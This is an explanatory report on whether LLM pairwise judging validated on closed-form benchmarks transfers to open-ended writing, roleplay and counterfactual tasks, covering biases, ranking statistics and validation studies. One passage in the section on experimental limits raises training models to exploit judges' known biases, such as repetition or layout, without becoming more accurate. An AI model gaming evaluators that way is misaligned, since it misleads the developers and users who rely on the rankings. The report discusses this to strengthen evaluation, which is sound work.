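# Whether automated pairwise judging validated on closed-form questions also works for open-ended writing, roleplay and counterfactual reasoning

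## How automated pairwise judging works and how it is validated

In automated pairwise judging, a language model reads two other models' answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Its choices across many prompts and pairs of models are then used to rank the models. Developers use this method because human raters are slow and expensive, and because many requests to chatbots, such as for a travel piece, a conversation in character, or a guess at how history might have gone, have no answer that a program could check.

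A closed-form question has a known right answer against which anyone can mark a response. An open-ended task has many acceptable responses and no answer key. Researchers can check a judge exactly on closed-form questions, but developers need it most on open-ended tasks. A judge transfers if it stays accurate on a different type of task from the one used to validate it.

### From answers to a ranking

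Every model being compared answers the same set of prompts. The judge then receives a prompt with two of the answers and returns a verdict. A statistical model turns the verdicts into one score per model.

The judge's instructions vary between studies. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, told the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then declare a winner or a tie. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, asked the judge only which of the two answers it was more confident was correct, and did not allow ties. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows the judge two correct answers and asks which came from the more capable model. "Which is correct?" makes little sense for a short story, so moving from closed-form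 questions to stories means changing the instruction as well as the prompts, and the earlier validation covered only the old instruction.

Judges often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, so careful users show them each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same answer won both times and recorded a tie otherwise. They also describe assigning the order at random, which needs only one judgement per pair and lets the effect cancel out over many comparisons.

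Comparing every pair of *m* models on *n* prompts takes *n* × *m*(*m* − 1)/2 comparisons, and twice as many calls to the judge if it sees each pair of answers in both orders. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ran the full design for 22 models and 750 prompts, using 173,250 comparisons per judge. Comparing every model with a single fixed opponent, the anchor, took 16,500 comparisons but only approximates the full ranking.

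Most studies then fit a Bradley-Terry model. It gives each model *i* a strength θ<sub>i</sub> and sets the probability that model *i* beats model *j* at

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta_j - \theta_i}}$$

The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Suppose model A beats model B in 75 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, and the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 3, or about 1.10. If B beats C by the same margin, the gap between A and C is 2.20, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A will beat C in 90 of 100 comparisons. Only the gaps matter, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions. As Remeli and Hardt point out, a Bradley-Terry table therefore doesn't show whether the top model is any good at the task, since all the models may have failed it.

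Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, count each tie as half a win for each side, so 70 wins, 10 ties and 20 losses are equivalent to 75 wins in 100. They found that the ranking needs many more comparisons to settle when ties are frequent. A verdict also records which output won but not by how much, so a model that occasionally produces very bad output can keep its rank. When Levtsov and Ustalov attached long random strings to 5% of outputs in a text-generation test, scores based on edit distance dropped sharply while the pairwise ranking hardly changed.

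### Four biases

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Length bias is a preference for the longer answer even when the extra text adds nothing. Style bias is a preference for a certain look or manner, such as headings, bold type and lists, regardless of content. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of its model family.

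Swapping the order of the answers addresses position bias but not the other three biases. To account for those, Remeli and Hardt add terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for each pair's answer lengths, their counts of headers, bold elements and lists, and whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family. Fitting the formula estimates how much each feature sways the verdict, separately from the models' strengths.

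### What a judge's verdicts are checked against

Validating a judge means comparing its verdicts with a criterion, which for closed-form questions is the answer key. The key can check an individual verdict only on a discriminative pair, in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong. It can't check the judge's preference between two correct answers or two wrong ones.

On open-ended tasks, automated judges are validated against human choices, which can come from experts or a crowd. The main source of crowd votes has been Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the response they prefer before learning which models they were talking to. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025), for example, treats the Arena's ratings as the true order and scores automatic rankings by how close they are to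 it. Human preferences are a less definite criterion than an answer key because people differ in what they like.

A judge's agreement with human choices should be compared with the human ceiling, the rate at which qualified people agree with one another on the same pairs. If two experts choose the same story 70% of the time, a judge that matches an expert 70% of the time is doing about as well as another expert would. The same rate would be very poor on arithmetic problems. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applied this idea using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Human annotators had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another on 1,994 items. Of 54 judges, 36 had scores that correlated strongly with the human ones (0.80 or more), but only 27 also agreed with people about as well as people agree with one another.

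### Two measures that can come apart

Pair-level accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the judge picks the better answer according to the criterion. Rank agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of models matches the ranking based on the criterion.

The usual measure of rank agreement here is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of models and call it concordant if the two rankings put it in the same order and discordant if they do not. Then

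$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where *C* and *D* are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones come out near 0. Kendall's distance, (1 − τ)/2, is the share of model pairs in the wrong order. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) has a convenient small case: if one ranking runs A, B, C and the other B, A, C, two pairs agree and one does not, so tau is 1/3. The distance is also 1/3, since one pair in three is out of order. Some papers report Spearman's rho instead, a correlation between the two sets of ranks.

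A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, and it can happen in either direction. Suppose the criterion prefers model A's answer to model B's on 600 prompts out of 1,000. One judge errs at random on 30% of the pairs. It can be expected to give A 420 of its 600 deserved wins plus 120 undeserved ones, 540 in all, so A still comes out ahead. A more accurate judge errs on only 15% of the pairs, but all 150 errors go against A, perhaps because B belongs to the judge's own family. Now A has 450 wins and B has 550. The judge with 70% accuracy gets the order right, and the one with 85% gets it wrong. What matters for a ranking is whether the errors lean towards particular models. (Random errors cancel only over many prompts, so small categories of questions bring an error of their own.)

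Judges often compare models more reliably than they decide individual cases. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that judges of mathematical answers were wrong on roughly one verdict in five but consistently identified the better model overall. In *ProactBench* (2026), which compares judges with each other rather than with a criterion, kappa on single labels ranged from 0.35 to 0.46, while the correlation between the judges' rankings of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.89. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain this gap by arguing that pair-level agreement mostly reflects comparisons between closely matched texts or systems, where disagreement is expected and has little effect on the ranking. The ranking depends on comparisons between texts or systems that are further apart, which barely affect the agreement figure. They conclude that researchers have dismissed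 some judges too quickly.

This is a fair defence of rank agreement, but rank agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that a larger and more varied set of systems makes a high correlation easier to reach, even for a judge that cannot separate the best few. With only a few systems, the measure is coarse. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on nine systems, which make 36 pairs. Two judges reached a tau of 0.889 (2 pairs in the wrong order), two reached 0.667 (6 pairs) and one reached 0.167 (15 pairs). For every judge, even the worst, the result fell within the range that random errors at its own error rate would produce. Tau over nine systems therefore could not show whether a judge's errors were random or came from bias, which one would want to know before trusting it on new material.

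A single overall correlation can also overstate how well a judge chooses between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied judges that score answers one at a time, on a task where the judge had to pick the best of four answers to the same prompt. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall but only 0.27 within a prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. The judge's picks captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice. In a test with two answers per prompt, asking for a direct comparison raised that share from about 21% to 61%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) avoids this problem by computing agreement within each prompt and then averaging the results.

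### The question sets that fixed the categories

Writing, roleplay and counterfactual questions became standard categories through two small question sets from 2023. The earlier set came with *Vicuna*, a March 2023 blog post by LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and other universities. The post introduced a chatbot of the same name and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare it with four others. GPT-4 also wrote the 80 questions. The post describes eight categories of ten questions each, but the question file has nine labels because seven coding and three mathematics problems share one block of ten.

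The second set, MT-Bench, also has 80 questions, each with a follow-up turn. Zheng and colleagues, many of whom had worked on Vicuna, designed these by hand, with ten in each of eight categories. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), the categories came from an analysis of what users had typed into the Arena.

| Kind of prompt | Vicuna | MT-Bench | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
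| Writing | 10 | 10 | Write a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii |
| Roleplay | 10 | 10 | Introduce yourself as a medieval knight at a royal banquet |
| Counterfactual | 10 | none | What if the Suez Canal had never been constructed? |
| Generic advice | 10 | none | How can I manage my time better? |
| Knowledge | 10 | none | How do vaccinations work, and what is herd immunity? |
| Common sense | 10 | none | How can you tell if a restaurant is popular with locals? |
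| Fermi estimates | 10 | none | How many lightning strikes occur on Earth each day? |
| Coding | 7 | 10 | Implement binary search on a sorted array |
| Mathematics | 3 | 10 | Solve 3x + 10 = 5(x − 2) |
| Reasoning | none | 10 | You overtake the second runner in a race; what is your position? |
| Extraction | none | 10 | Find the most profitable company in a passage and name its chief executive |
| Science and engineering | none | 10 | Outline the two main stages of photosynthesis |
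| Humanities | none | 10 | How did Socrates challenge the thinking of his time? |

MT-Bench kept the Vicuna set's writing and roleplay categories but not its counterfactual one. The category labels are also loose. Some of MT-Bench's roleplay prompts ask the model to act as a mathematics teacher or to prove a theorem in rhyme, so a judge can assess correctness as well as performance. The Vicuna set's maintainers soon recommended MT-Bench instead, calling the older questions "relatively easy" in a notice reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

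### What MT-Bench established in 2023

The MT-Bench results made automated judging respectable. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they treated as experts. As a pairwise judge, GPT-4 matched an expert's vote 66% of the time with ties included and 85% without them, compared with 33% and 50% for guessing. Two experts agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties and 81% without. These figures are for the opening turn of each conversation, and those for the follow-up turn differ little. On a sample of Arena votes, GPT-4's agreement was 64% with ties and 87% without.

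GPT-4 agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other, but the paper's appendix explains why the two figures aren't directly comparable. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, so human agreement is 1/3, yet a judge that votes A matches two of the three voters. A judge that always sided with the majority would therefore beat the human figure without having better judgment than the experts. The appendix also reports how often the majority's choice matches an individual vote, which is the highest agreement any judge could reach: 81% with ties and 90% without. GPT-4 came close to this limit without ties, at 85%, but fell well short of it with ties, at 66%, so much of the shortfall lies in close calls. Agreement also rose from 70% when the models being compared were evenly matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal.

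When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's reasoning. Experts found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

All these agreement rates pool the eight groups of questions, so they are weak evidence about writing or roleplay alone. In one test that did separate the groups, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gives two answers of similar quality, and checked whether the judge's verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped. It did for 86% of mathematics and coding questions, 68% of roleplay questions, 42% of writing questions and 36% of humanities questions. This suggests the judge is most consistent on questions with a right answer.

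A consistent judge can still be wrong, and GPT-4 made errors when judging answers to mathematics and reasoning questions. In 20 trials on ten mathematics questions, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct 14 times. In one case, it correctly calculated the cost of some books as $280 when asked directly, but endorsed an answer of $295 when the prompt included it, copying the mistake into its own arithmetic. Telling it to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6 in 20. Having it solve the problem separately and then showing it that solution as a reference cut them to 3. Twenty trials are very few, but the earlier Vicuna post also described GPT-4 as "not very good at judging coding/math tasks". The most effective remedy also requires a single solution to compare answers with, which a story does not have.

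In 2023, researchers validated the automated judge on mixed chat prompts, most of them open-ended, and doubted its reliability on questions with an answer key. The first concern about transfer was therefore the reverse of this report's question. Three years later, Remeli and Hardt ran a large test against answer keys. They found that pairwise rankings agreed closely with accuracy on closed-form benchmarks, but left open whether the same is true in open-ended settings.

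## What tests on closed-form questions have shown

Remeli and Hardt tested whether a ranking of models built only from a judge's choices would match a ranking by accuracy, using five benchmarks whose answer keys were hidden from the judge. On four benchmarks, their main judge misordered fewer than 10% of model pairs. On the fifth, where it could answer hardly any of the questions, it misordered about 20%.

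### How the test worked

MMLU-Pro contains exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, SimpleQA of short factual questions, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) of mixed reasoning tasks. MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and part of BBH are normally multiple choice. Remeli and Hardt removed the answer options so that models had to reply in their own words, because a one-letter reply has no length, layout or tone that could sway a judge. They dropped questions that make no sense without options, such as those asking for the odd one out, and this reduced BBH to 17 tasks.

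The accuracy ranking for the multiple-choice benchmarks still came from the versions with options. Models may rank differently with and without options, so some of the disagreement may come from the change in format rather than from the judge. The researchers therefore consider their agreement figures conservative. For GSM8K and SimpleQA, which have no options, they used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to mark each answer against the key.

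Each benchmark started with 24 candidate models (48 for GSM8K). A model was kept only if a final answer could be extracted from more than 90% of its responses and its accuracy was above a baseline, such as 25% on GPQA Diamond. Then, whenever two models were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, one of them was removed. This left between 10 and 27 models per benchmark.

The last filter makes the models easier to rank because it removes the pairs that are hardest to put in order. The researchers reran the analysis without this filter on GSM8K, where it had removed the largest share of models. The number of models rose from 27 to 41, and Kendall's tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. Even so, the models differed widely in accuracy, from 4.4% to 53.8% on SimpleQA, and such wide spacing raises rank agreement whatever the quality of the judge.

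The main judge was gpt-oss-20b. The others were the larger gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Microsoft's phi-4 and Google's gemma-3-27b-it. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA, the judge compared every available pair of answers. On GSM8K and BBH, it compared a random sample of 20–30% of the pairs, or about 100,000 comparisons on GSM8K and about 115,000 on BBH.

### How closely the rankings matched

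| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Model pairs | Pairs in the wrong order | Kendall's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 492 | 12 | 66 | 4 | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 126 | 10 | 45 | 4 | 8.9% |
| GSM8K | 1,318 | 27 | 351 | 26 | 7.4% |
| BBH | 4,583 | 13 | 78 | 6 | 7.7% |
| SimpleQA | 500 | 11 | 55 | 11 | 20% |

These results use gpt-oss-20b as judge. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a distance of 6% on MMLU-Pro means that four swaps of neighbouring models would turn the judge's ranking into the accuracy ranking. For SimpleQA, Remeli and Hardt give a distance of 20% in the text, but the tau of 0.56 in their appendix corresponds to 22%. The Spearman correlation "above 0.9" in their abstract applies to the other four benchmarks.

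The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was fairly good at those four, scoring in the top half of the field on each. On SimpleQA, it answered 4.9% of questions correctly and came last. Most of the evidence for close agreement therefore comes from tasks the judge was competent at.

The statistical method used to turn verdicts into a ranking mattered less. Averaged over the five benchmarks, tau was 0.79 with Bradley-Terry scores, 0.77 with each model's share of wins, and 0.72 with Elo, a chess rating system that updates scores after each comparison.

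### Comparing answers or marking them

As a baseline, Remeli and Hardt had the judge mark answers one at a time. The judge saw the question and the answer, but not the answer key, and labelled the answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. This takes one call per answer, while the pairwise method used roughly two to five times as many calls.

With gpt-oss-20b, the average tau was 0.80 for pairwise judging and 0.76 for direct marking. With the stronger judges, direct marking did as well or slightly better, averaging 0.83 against 0.82 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.85 against 0.81 for o3. Results on individual benchmarks vary much more than these averages. Each cell below gives tau for pairwise judging, then for direct marking.

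| Judge | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K | BBH | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.71 / 0.66 |
| o3 | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.96 |
| phi-4 | 0.91 / −0.09 | 0.51 / 0.07 | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.85 / 0.44 | 0.16 / −0.48 |
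| gemma-3-27b-it | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.38 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.62 | 0.24 / 0.67 |

When gpt-oss-20b was the judge, the advantage of pairwise judging over direct marking came entirely from SimpleQA. Direct marking put 38.2% of model pairs in the wrong order on that benchmark, nearly twice as many as pairwise judging, but it did better on the other four. When the judge was o3, which could answer 59.3% of the SimpleQA questions, direct marking came close to the true order. On this evidence, a developer whose judge can do the task has little reason to prefer pairwise judging. Remeli and Hardt argue that it is still the safer choice, because without an answer key nobody can tell whether a judge is more like o3 or gpt-oss-20b.

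Four of the five judges answered fewer than 10% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and for three of these four, pairwise judging ranked the models better than direct marking did. The exception was gemma-3-27b-it, which wasn't a good marker, since it accepted 91.3% of attempted answers as correct. Its direct marking still ordered the models fairly well because it rejected 7.6–21.6% of answers from the three least accurate models and only 1.2–2.2% from the three most accurate.

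Direct marking failed with phi-4 because the model labelled 1,547 of 2,018 unattempted answers as incorrect, which penalised the Claude models for declining to answer when unsure. The pairwise test avoided this problem because the researchers had removed every pair containing an unattempted answer. Part of the pairwise advantage here may come from that filtering.

The results also support the claim that pairwise rankings work with weak judges less strongly than the abstract suggests. Phi-4's ranking had a tau of 0.16, which means that about 23 of the 55 model pairs were in the wrong order. Gemma-3-27b-it's had a tau of 0.24, which means about 21 were. Both gpt-oss models did much better, even though they could answer no more of the questions than the other two judges. Unlike those two, they reason at length before replying, which might explain the difference, but four judges are too few to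 tell.

Direct marking remains uneven in newer models. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested how well models find errors in single solutions on the Hard2Verify benchmark, using a score out of 100 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73.7. Most of the errors Opus flagged were real, but it missed more than a third of the actual errors.

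### Pairs that correctness cannot decide

In about 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons, both answers were correct or both were wrong. The more accurate model still tended to win these non-discriminative pairs. Rankings built from them alone had an average tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for rankings built from all pairs.

Using only discriminative pairs cut Kendall's distance from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BBH. It did not help on SimpleQA or GPQA Diamond, perhaps because too few pairs remained.

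A fault the researchers call echo partly explains the 0.68. A model that echoes keeps writing after its final answer, either repeating it or making up further questions and answers in the same format. In BBH, gpt-oss-120b detected echo in 65% of answers, but the rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 97.8% for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. Weak models echoed more, so a judge that penalised echo would favour stronger models without checking any answers.

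To test whether echo changed verdicts, Remeli and Hardt took 500 BBH pairs in which neither answer echoed and appended the question and answer three more times to one answer or the other. They used o3 as the judge. Without the repetition, o3 chose answer A 65% of the time. It chose A 29% of the time when the repetition was added to A and 81% when it was added to B. The difference between the two altered versions is 52 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 46 to 57.

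On discriminative pairs, the difference fell to 7 points. The confidence interval ran from 21 points against the echoing answer to 6 points in its favour, so the true difference could be zero. Remeli and Hardt conclude that the judge relies on correctness when one answer is right and the other wrong, and otherwise falls back on echo. The direction of this finding is convincing, but with only 108 discriminative pairs per condition, the test could have missed a moderate effect. The judge was also strong, and one that can't tell which answer is correct might rely on echo for discriminative pairs too.

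Echo was a useful cue because it happened to correlate with lower accuracy in this set of models. It would be much less useful for comparing models that all stop generating at the right point.

Remeli and Hardt also corrected the Bradley-Terry scores for style, for self-preference, and for both together. With gpt-oss-20b as judge, the ranking improved somewhat on MMLU-Pro and hardly changed on the other benchmarks. The effects were similarly small with the other judges. The judges may still have been biased, but their biases rarely changed which of two models ranked higher when the models' accuracy differed by at least a point and often by far more.

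### What the experiment could not test

On their slides for the ICML 2026 conference, Remeli and Hardt answer their own question with "In this verifiable setting, yes!" They ask the judge which answer is more likely to be correct, which makes sense only when answers can be correct or incorrect. The same instruction would not work for comparing two ghost stories.

Remeli and Hardt also did not test models trained to win comparisons. A developer who knew that judges penalise repetition, or reward some layout, could train a model to exploit this without making it more accurate. In a plain-language summary, Remeli and Hardt call for more work to make sure that pairwise systems cannot easily be tricked. Kendall's distance also does not account for where in the ranking mistakes fall. Placing the best of ten models sixth counts the same as swapping five separate pairs of neighbours, although the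 difference matters a great deal to a reader looking for the best model.

### JudgeBench and hard pairs

The rankings pool thousands of verdicts, but someone who uses a judge to choose a single answer needs to know how often its individual verdicts are right. That accuracy depends on how hard the pair is to judge.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) designed *JudgeBench* to make the pairs as hard as possible while keeping an objective label. They took difficult questions with answer keys or automatic checks, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and kept only the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. Both answers come from the same model, so they are similar in style, and a judge can't succeed by recognising a stronger model's style. The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge,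 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

Early scores were poor. GPT-4o judged 50.9% of pairs correctly with a bare instruction and 56.6% when the prompt had it write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 64.3%. The reasoning models of the time did better, up to 80.9% for o3-mini at its highest setting.

Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as an error. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, not the 50% they compare these figures with. GPT-4o did better than chance, but still badly.

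These models are all old now, but newer judges still often disagree about correctness. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges compared pairs of answers from 17 public datasets, both overall and on individual qualities such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on the individual qualities 85.9% of the time on average, but on which final answer was correct only 66% of the time.

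Tan and colleagues also checked whether judging an answer is easier than producing one. They had four models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the pairs, and overall the two scores were close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly; GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6%. The match was looser within subjects. In mathematics, GPT-4o solved 59% but judged 75% correctly. In coding, Claude solved 88% but judged only 64% correctly, which suggests that finding the bug in someone else's program is harder than writing a working one. (A solver has no even chance of guessing right, so equal percentages don't mean equal skill.)

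Judges were particularly bad at detecting their own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. The other judges' scores also fell, though by much less, so the new pairs were harder in general. A model that reasons its way to a wrong answer is likely to favor the same reasoning when it acts as a judge.

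### Judging questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined this dependence question by question. They recruited financial professionals to write 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three human annotators marked each response correct or incorrect. The researchers excluded the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

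Five of the models then acted as judges. Each had already answered the same questions as a contestant, so its judgments could be split by whether its own answer had been correct. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the judges' verdicts and the human marks on 604 pairs, each containing one correct and one incorrect answer. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

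| Judge | Judge had answered correctly, no reference | Judge had answered wrongly, no reference | Judge had answered wrongly, its own answer as reference | Judge had answered wrongly, human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
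| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

All five judges agreed with people much less on questions they had got wrong. Those questions are probably harder in other ways too, so the gap alone doesn't prove that not knowing the answer caused the disagreement. The last column is better evidence, because giving the judges a correct answer to compare with restored most of the lost agreement. GPT-4o's kappa on the same questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83. Marking answers one at a time showed the same pattern, with GPT-4o's kappa at 0.16 on questions it had got wrong and 0.81 with a human-written reference.

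The reference answer has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues looked at the questions that GPT-4o could answer and pooled the results for all five judges. Kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with a human-written one and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after people had verified them. A subtly wrong reference lowered it to 0.21, well below the score with no reference. Such errors occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right result by faulty reasoning.

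The judges in this experiment are now old, and giving a judge a reference doesn't always help. In *AgentJudgeBench*, which covers 3,808 tasks in which a model has to call software tools in the right order, judges of all sizes levelled off at 77–82% accuracy on hard requests when they had no ground truth. Supplying it sometimes made their verdicts worse. A structured list of marking criteria improved their verdicts by up to 6.5 points. Such lists can also be written for stories and roleplay, which have no single correct answer.

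### How weak verdicts can produce a good ranking

On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b ordered about four-fifths of the model pairs correctly, though it could answer only one question in twenty. Simple algebra shows how a judge can do this even if it is unreliable on questions it can't answer.

Suppose model A answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and model B a share *b*. On discriminative pairs, the judge picks the correct answer with probability *q*, and on all other pairs it tosses a coin. The share of questions that only A gets right, minus the share that only B gets right, is always *a* − *b*, because the questions they both get right cancel out. The chance that A wins a comparison is then

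$$P(\text{A wins}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a - b)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If A is the more accurate model, it has the advantage as long as the judge is equally accurate for both models and even slightly better than chance (*q* above one half). Suppose A is 70% accurate, B is 60% accurate, and the judge is right on 60% of discriminative pairs. A would then win 51% of comparisons on average, or 54% if the judge were right on 90% of those pairs.

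A weak judge requires more data. For a model's lead over an even split to be twice its standard error, a 51% win rate requires about 10,000 independent comparisons, while a 54% win rate requires about 600. Pooling comparisons across opponents helps. On MMLU-Pro, each of the 12 models was compared with the 11 others on 492 questions, which gives 5,412 comparisons per model, although these aren't fully independent because each answer appears in many of them.

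Brocai and Becker give a second reason, which is that errors matter more on pairs that are further apart in strength. In a Bradley-Terry model, reversing one verdict between two items with a strength gap of Δ changes the log-probability of the data by exactly |Δ|. At a gap of 0.1, the stronger item should win 52.5% of the time, so a reversed verdict is hardly surprising. At a gap of 3, it should win 95% of the time, and a reversal changes the log-probability thirty times as much. In a simulation, Brocai and Becker created judges that all matched human choices on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The rankings became much worse as the errors moved from closely matched pairs to pairs with large strength gaps.

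Brocai and Becker saw something similar with real judges ranking 200 school texts by how easy they are to understand. When the order of the texts changed, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in only 22% of cases, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). They expect this effect to matter less for mathematics or code tasks with well-separated models, where few pairs are close. In Remeli and Hardt's experiment, averaging many slightly informative verdicts is probably the more important reason.

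Averaging cancels out choices on non-discriminative pairs only if the judge chooses A and B equally often. In the example above, 54% of pairs are non-discriminative if A and B make their mistakes independently. Suppose the judge slightly prefers B's style and chooses B on 52% of these pairs. With the weak judge, A's expected win rate drops from 51% to 49.9%, so B ranks first despite being ten points less accurate. With the strong judge, A still wins 52.9% of comparisons. The better a judge is at recognising correct answers, the more biased it can be before the ranking is wrong. On a task with no correct answers, every pair is non-discriminative, so the ranking depends entirely on influences on the judge other than correctness.

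## What a judge can rely on when there is no right answer

When a judge can't separate two answers by correctness, it decides by other features, or cues, such as length, layout, repetition and how smoothly one sentence follows from the last. On stories and roleplay, it may have nothing else to go on.

### A two-part model of a verdict

The following model is an illustration and makes no claim about what happens inside a judge. It extends the earlier formula, in which models A and B answer shares *a* and *b* of the questions correctly and the judge is right on discriminative pairs with probability *q*. Instead of tossing a coin on all other pairs, the judge now follows cues, which lead it to choose A's answer with probability *s*. If a share *D* of the pairs are discriminative, then

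$$P(\text{A wins}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a - b)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + (1 - D)\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The last term, which is new, is what A gains or loses through cues.

Suppose A is right on 70% of questions and B on 50%, independently of each other. Only A is right on 35% of questions and only B on 15%, so half the pairs are discriminative, meaning that exactly one answer is right. A judge that is 90% accurate on those pairs gives A 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 15 = 33 points of win rate and B the other 17. A needs just over 17 of the remaining 50 points to finish ahead, so it ranks first unless the judge favours B on more than about 66% of the non-discriminative pairs.

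Some cues are that strong. In Remeli and Hardt's repetition test, the judge chose the answer without repetition about 76% of the time, averaged over the two positions. A would lose first place through that cue alone only if it repeated itself in roughly three out of five answers while B never did.

A has less protection when fewer pairs are discriminative. In the table below, A is still the correct one in 70% of the discriminative pairs, and the judge is 90% accurate on them.

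| Discriminative pairs | Share of the other pairs that B must win to draw level |
|---|---|
| 50% | 66% |
| 25% | 55% |
| 10% | 52% |
| None | 50% |

In the last row, where the task is purely open-ended, A's win rate is *s*, and the judge's 90% accuracy no longer appears in the formula. Any consistent lean towards B's cues therefore puts B first. An open-ended ranking depends on *s*, but validation on closed-form questions mostly measures *q*.

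Real judges are messier than this and probably weigh correctness and cues together.

### Why the cues might carry over

To rank models correctly, *s* only has to be on the correct side of one half for each pair of models. The judge can meet this condition by favouring features that are more common in better models' stories, even without a theory of what makes a story good. Coherence and following instructions are plausible candidates because they help with almost any task. A model that loses track of a variable halfway through a proof may also lose track of which character has the key. Remeli and Hardt's results fit this argument, since the more accurate models tended to win even when correctness could not decide between two answers.

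If ability is this general, the judge's exact preferences hardly matter. When one model's stories are both more coherent and more vivid than another's, any judge that values both qualities will prefer the first model's stories, however it weights the two.

Many open-ended prompts also contain requirements that a judge can check. A Shakespearean sonnet has fourteen lines. A character who died in 1600 should not mention telephones. In a world without the Suez Canal, ships from London to Bombay would still have to go round Africa. When one answer meets such a requirement and the other doesn't, the pair is effectively discriminative, and the evidence from closed-form questions applies to it. But these pairs may not decide the overall result. If they make up 10% of the total, a lean of about two points towards B on the rest is enough to cancel A's lead. Their share should also fall as models improve,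 because two strong models will usually both meet the requirement.

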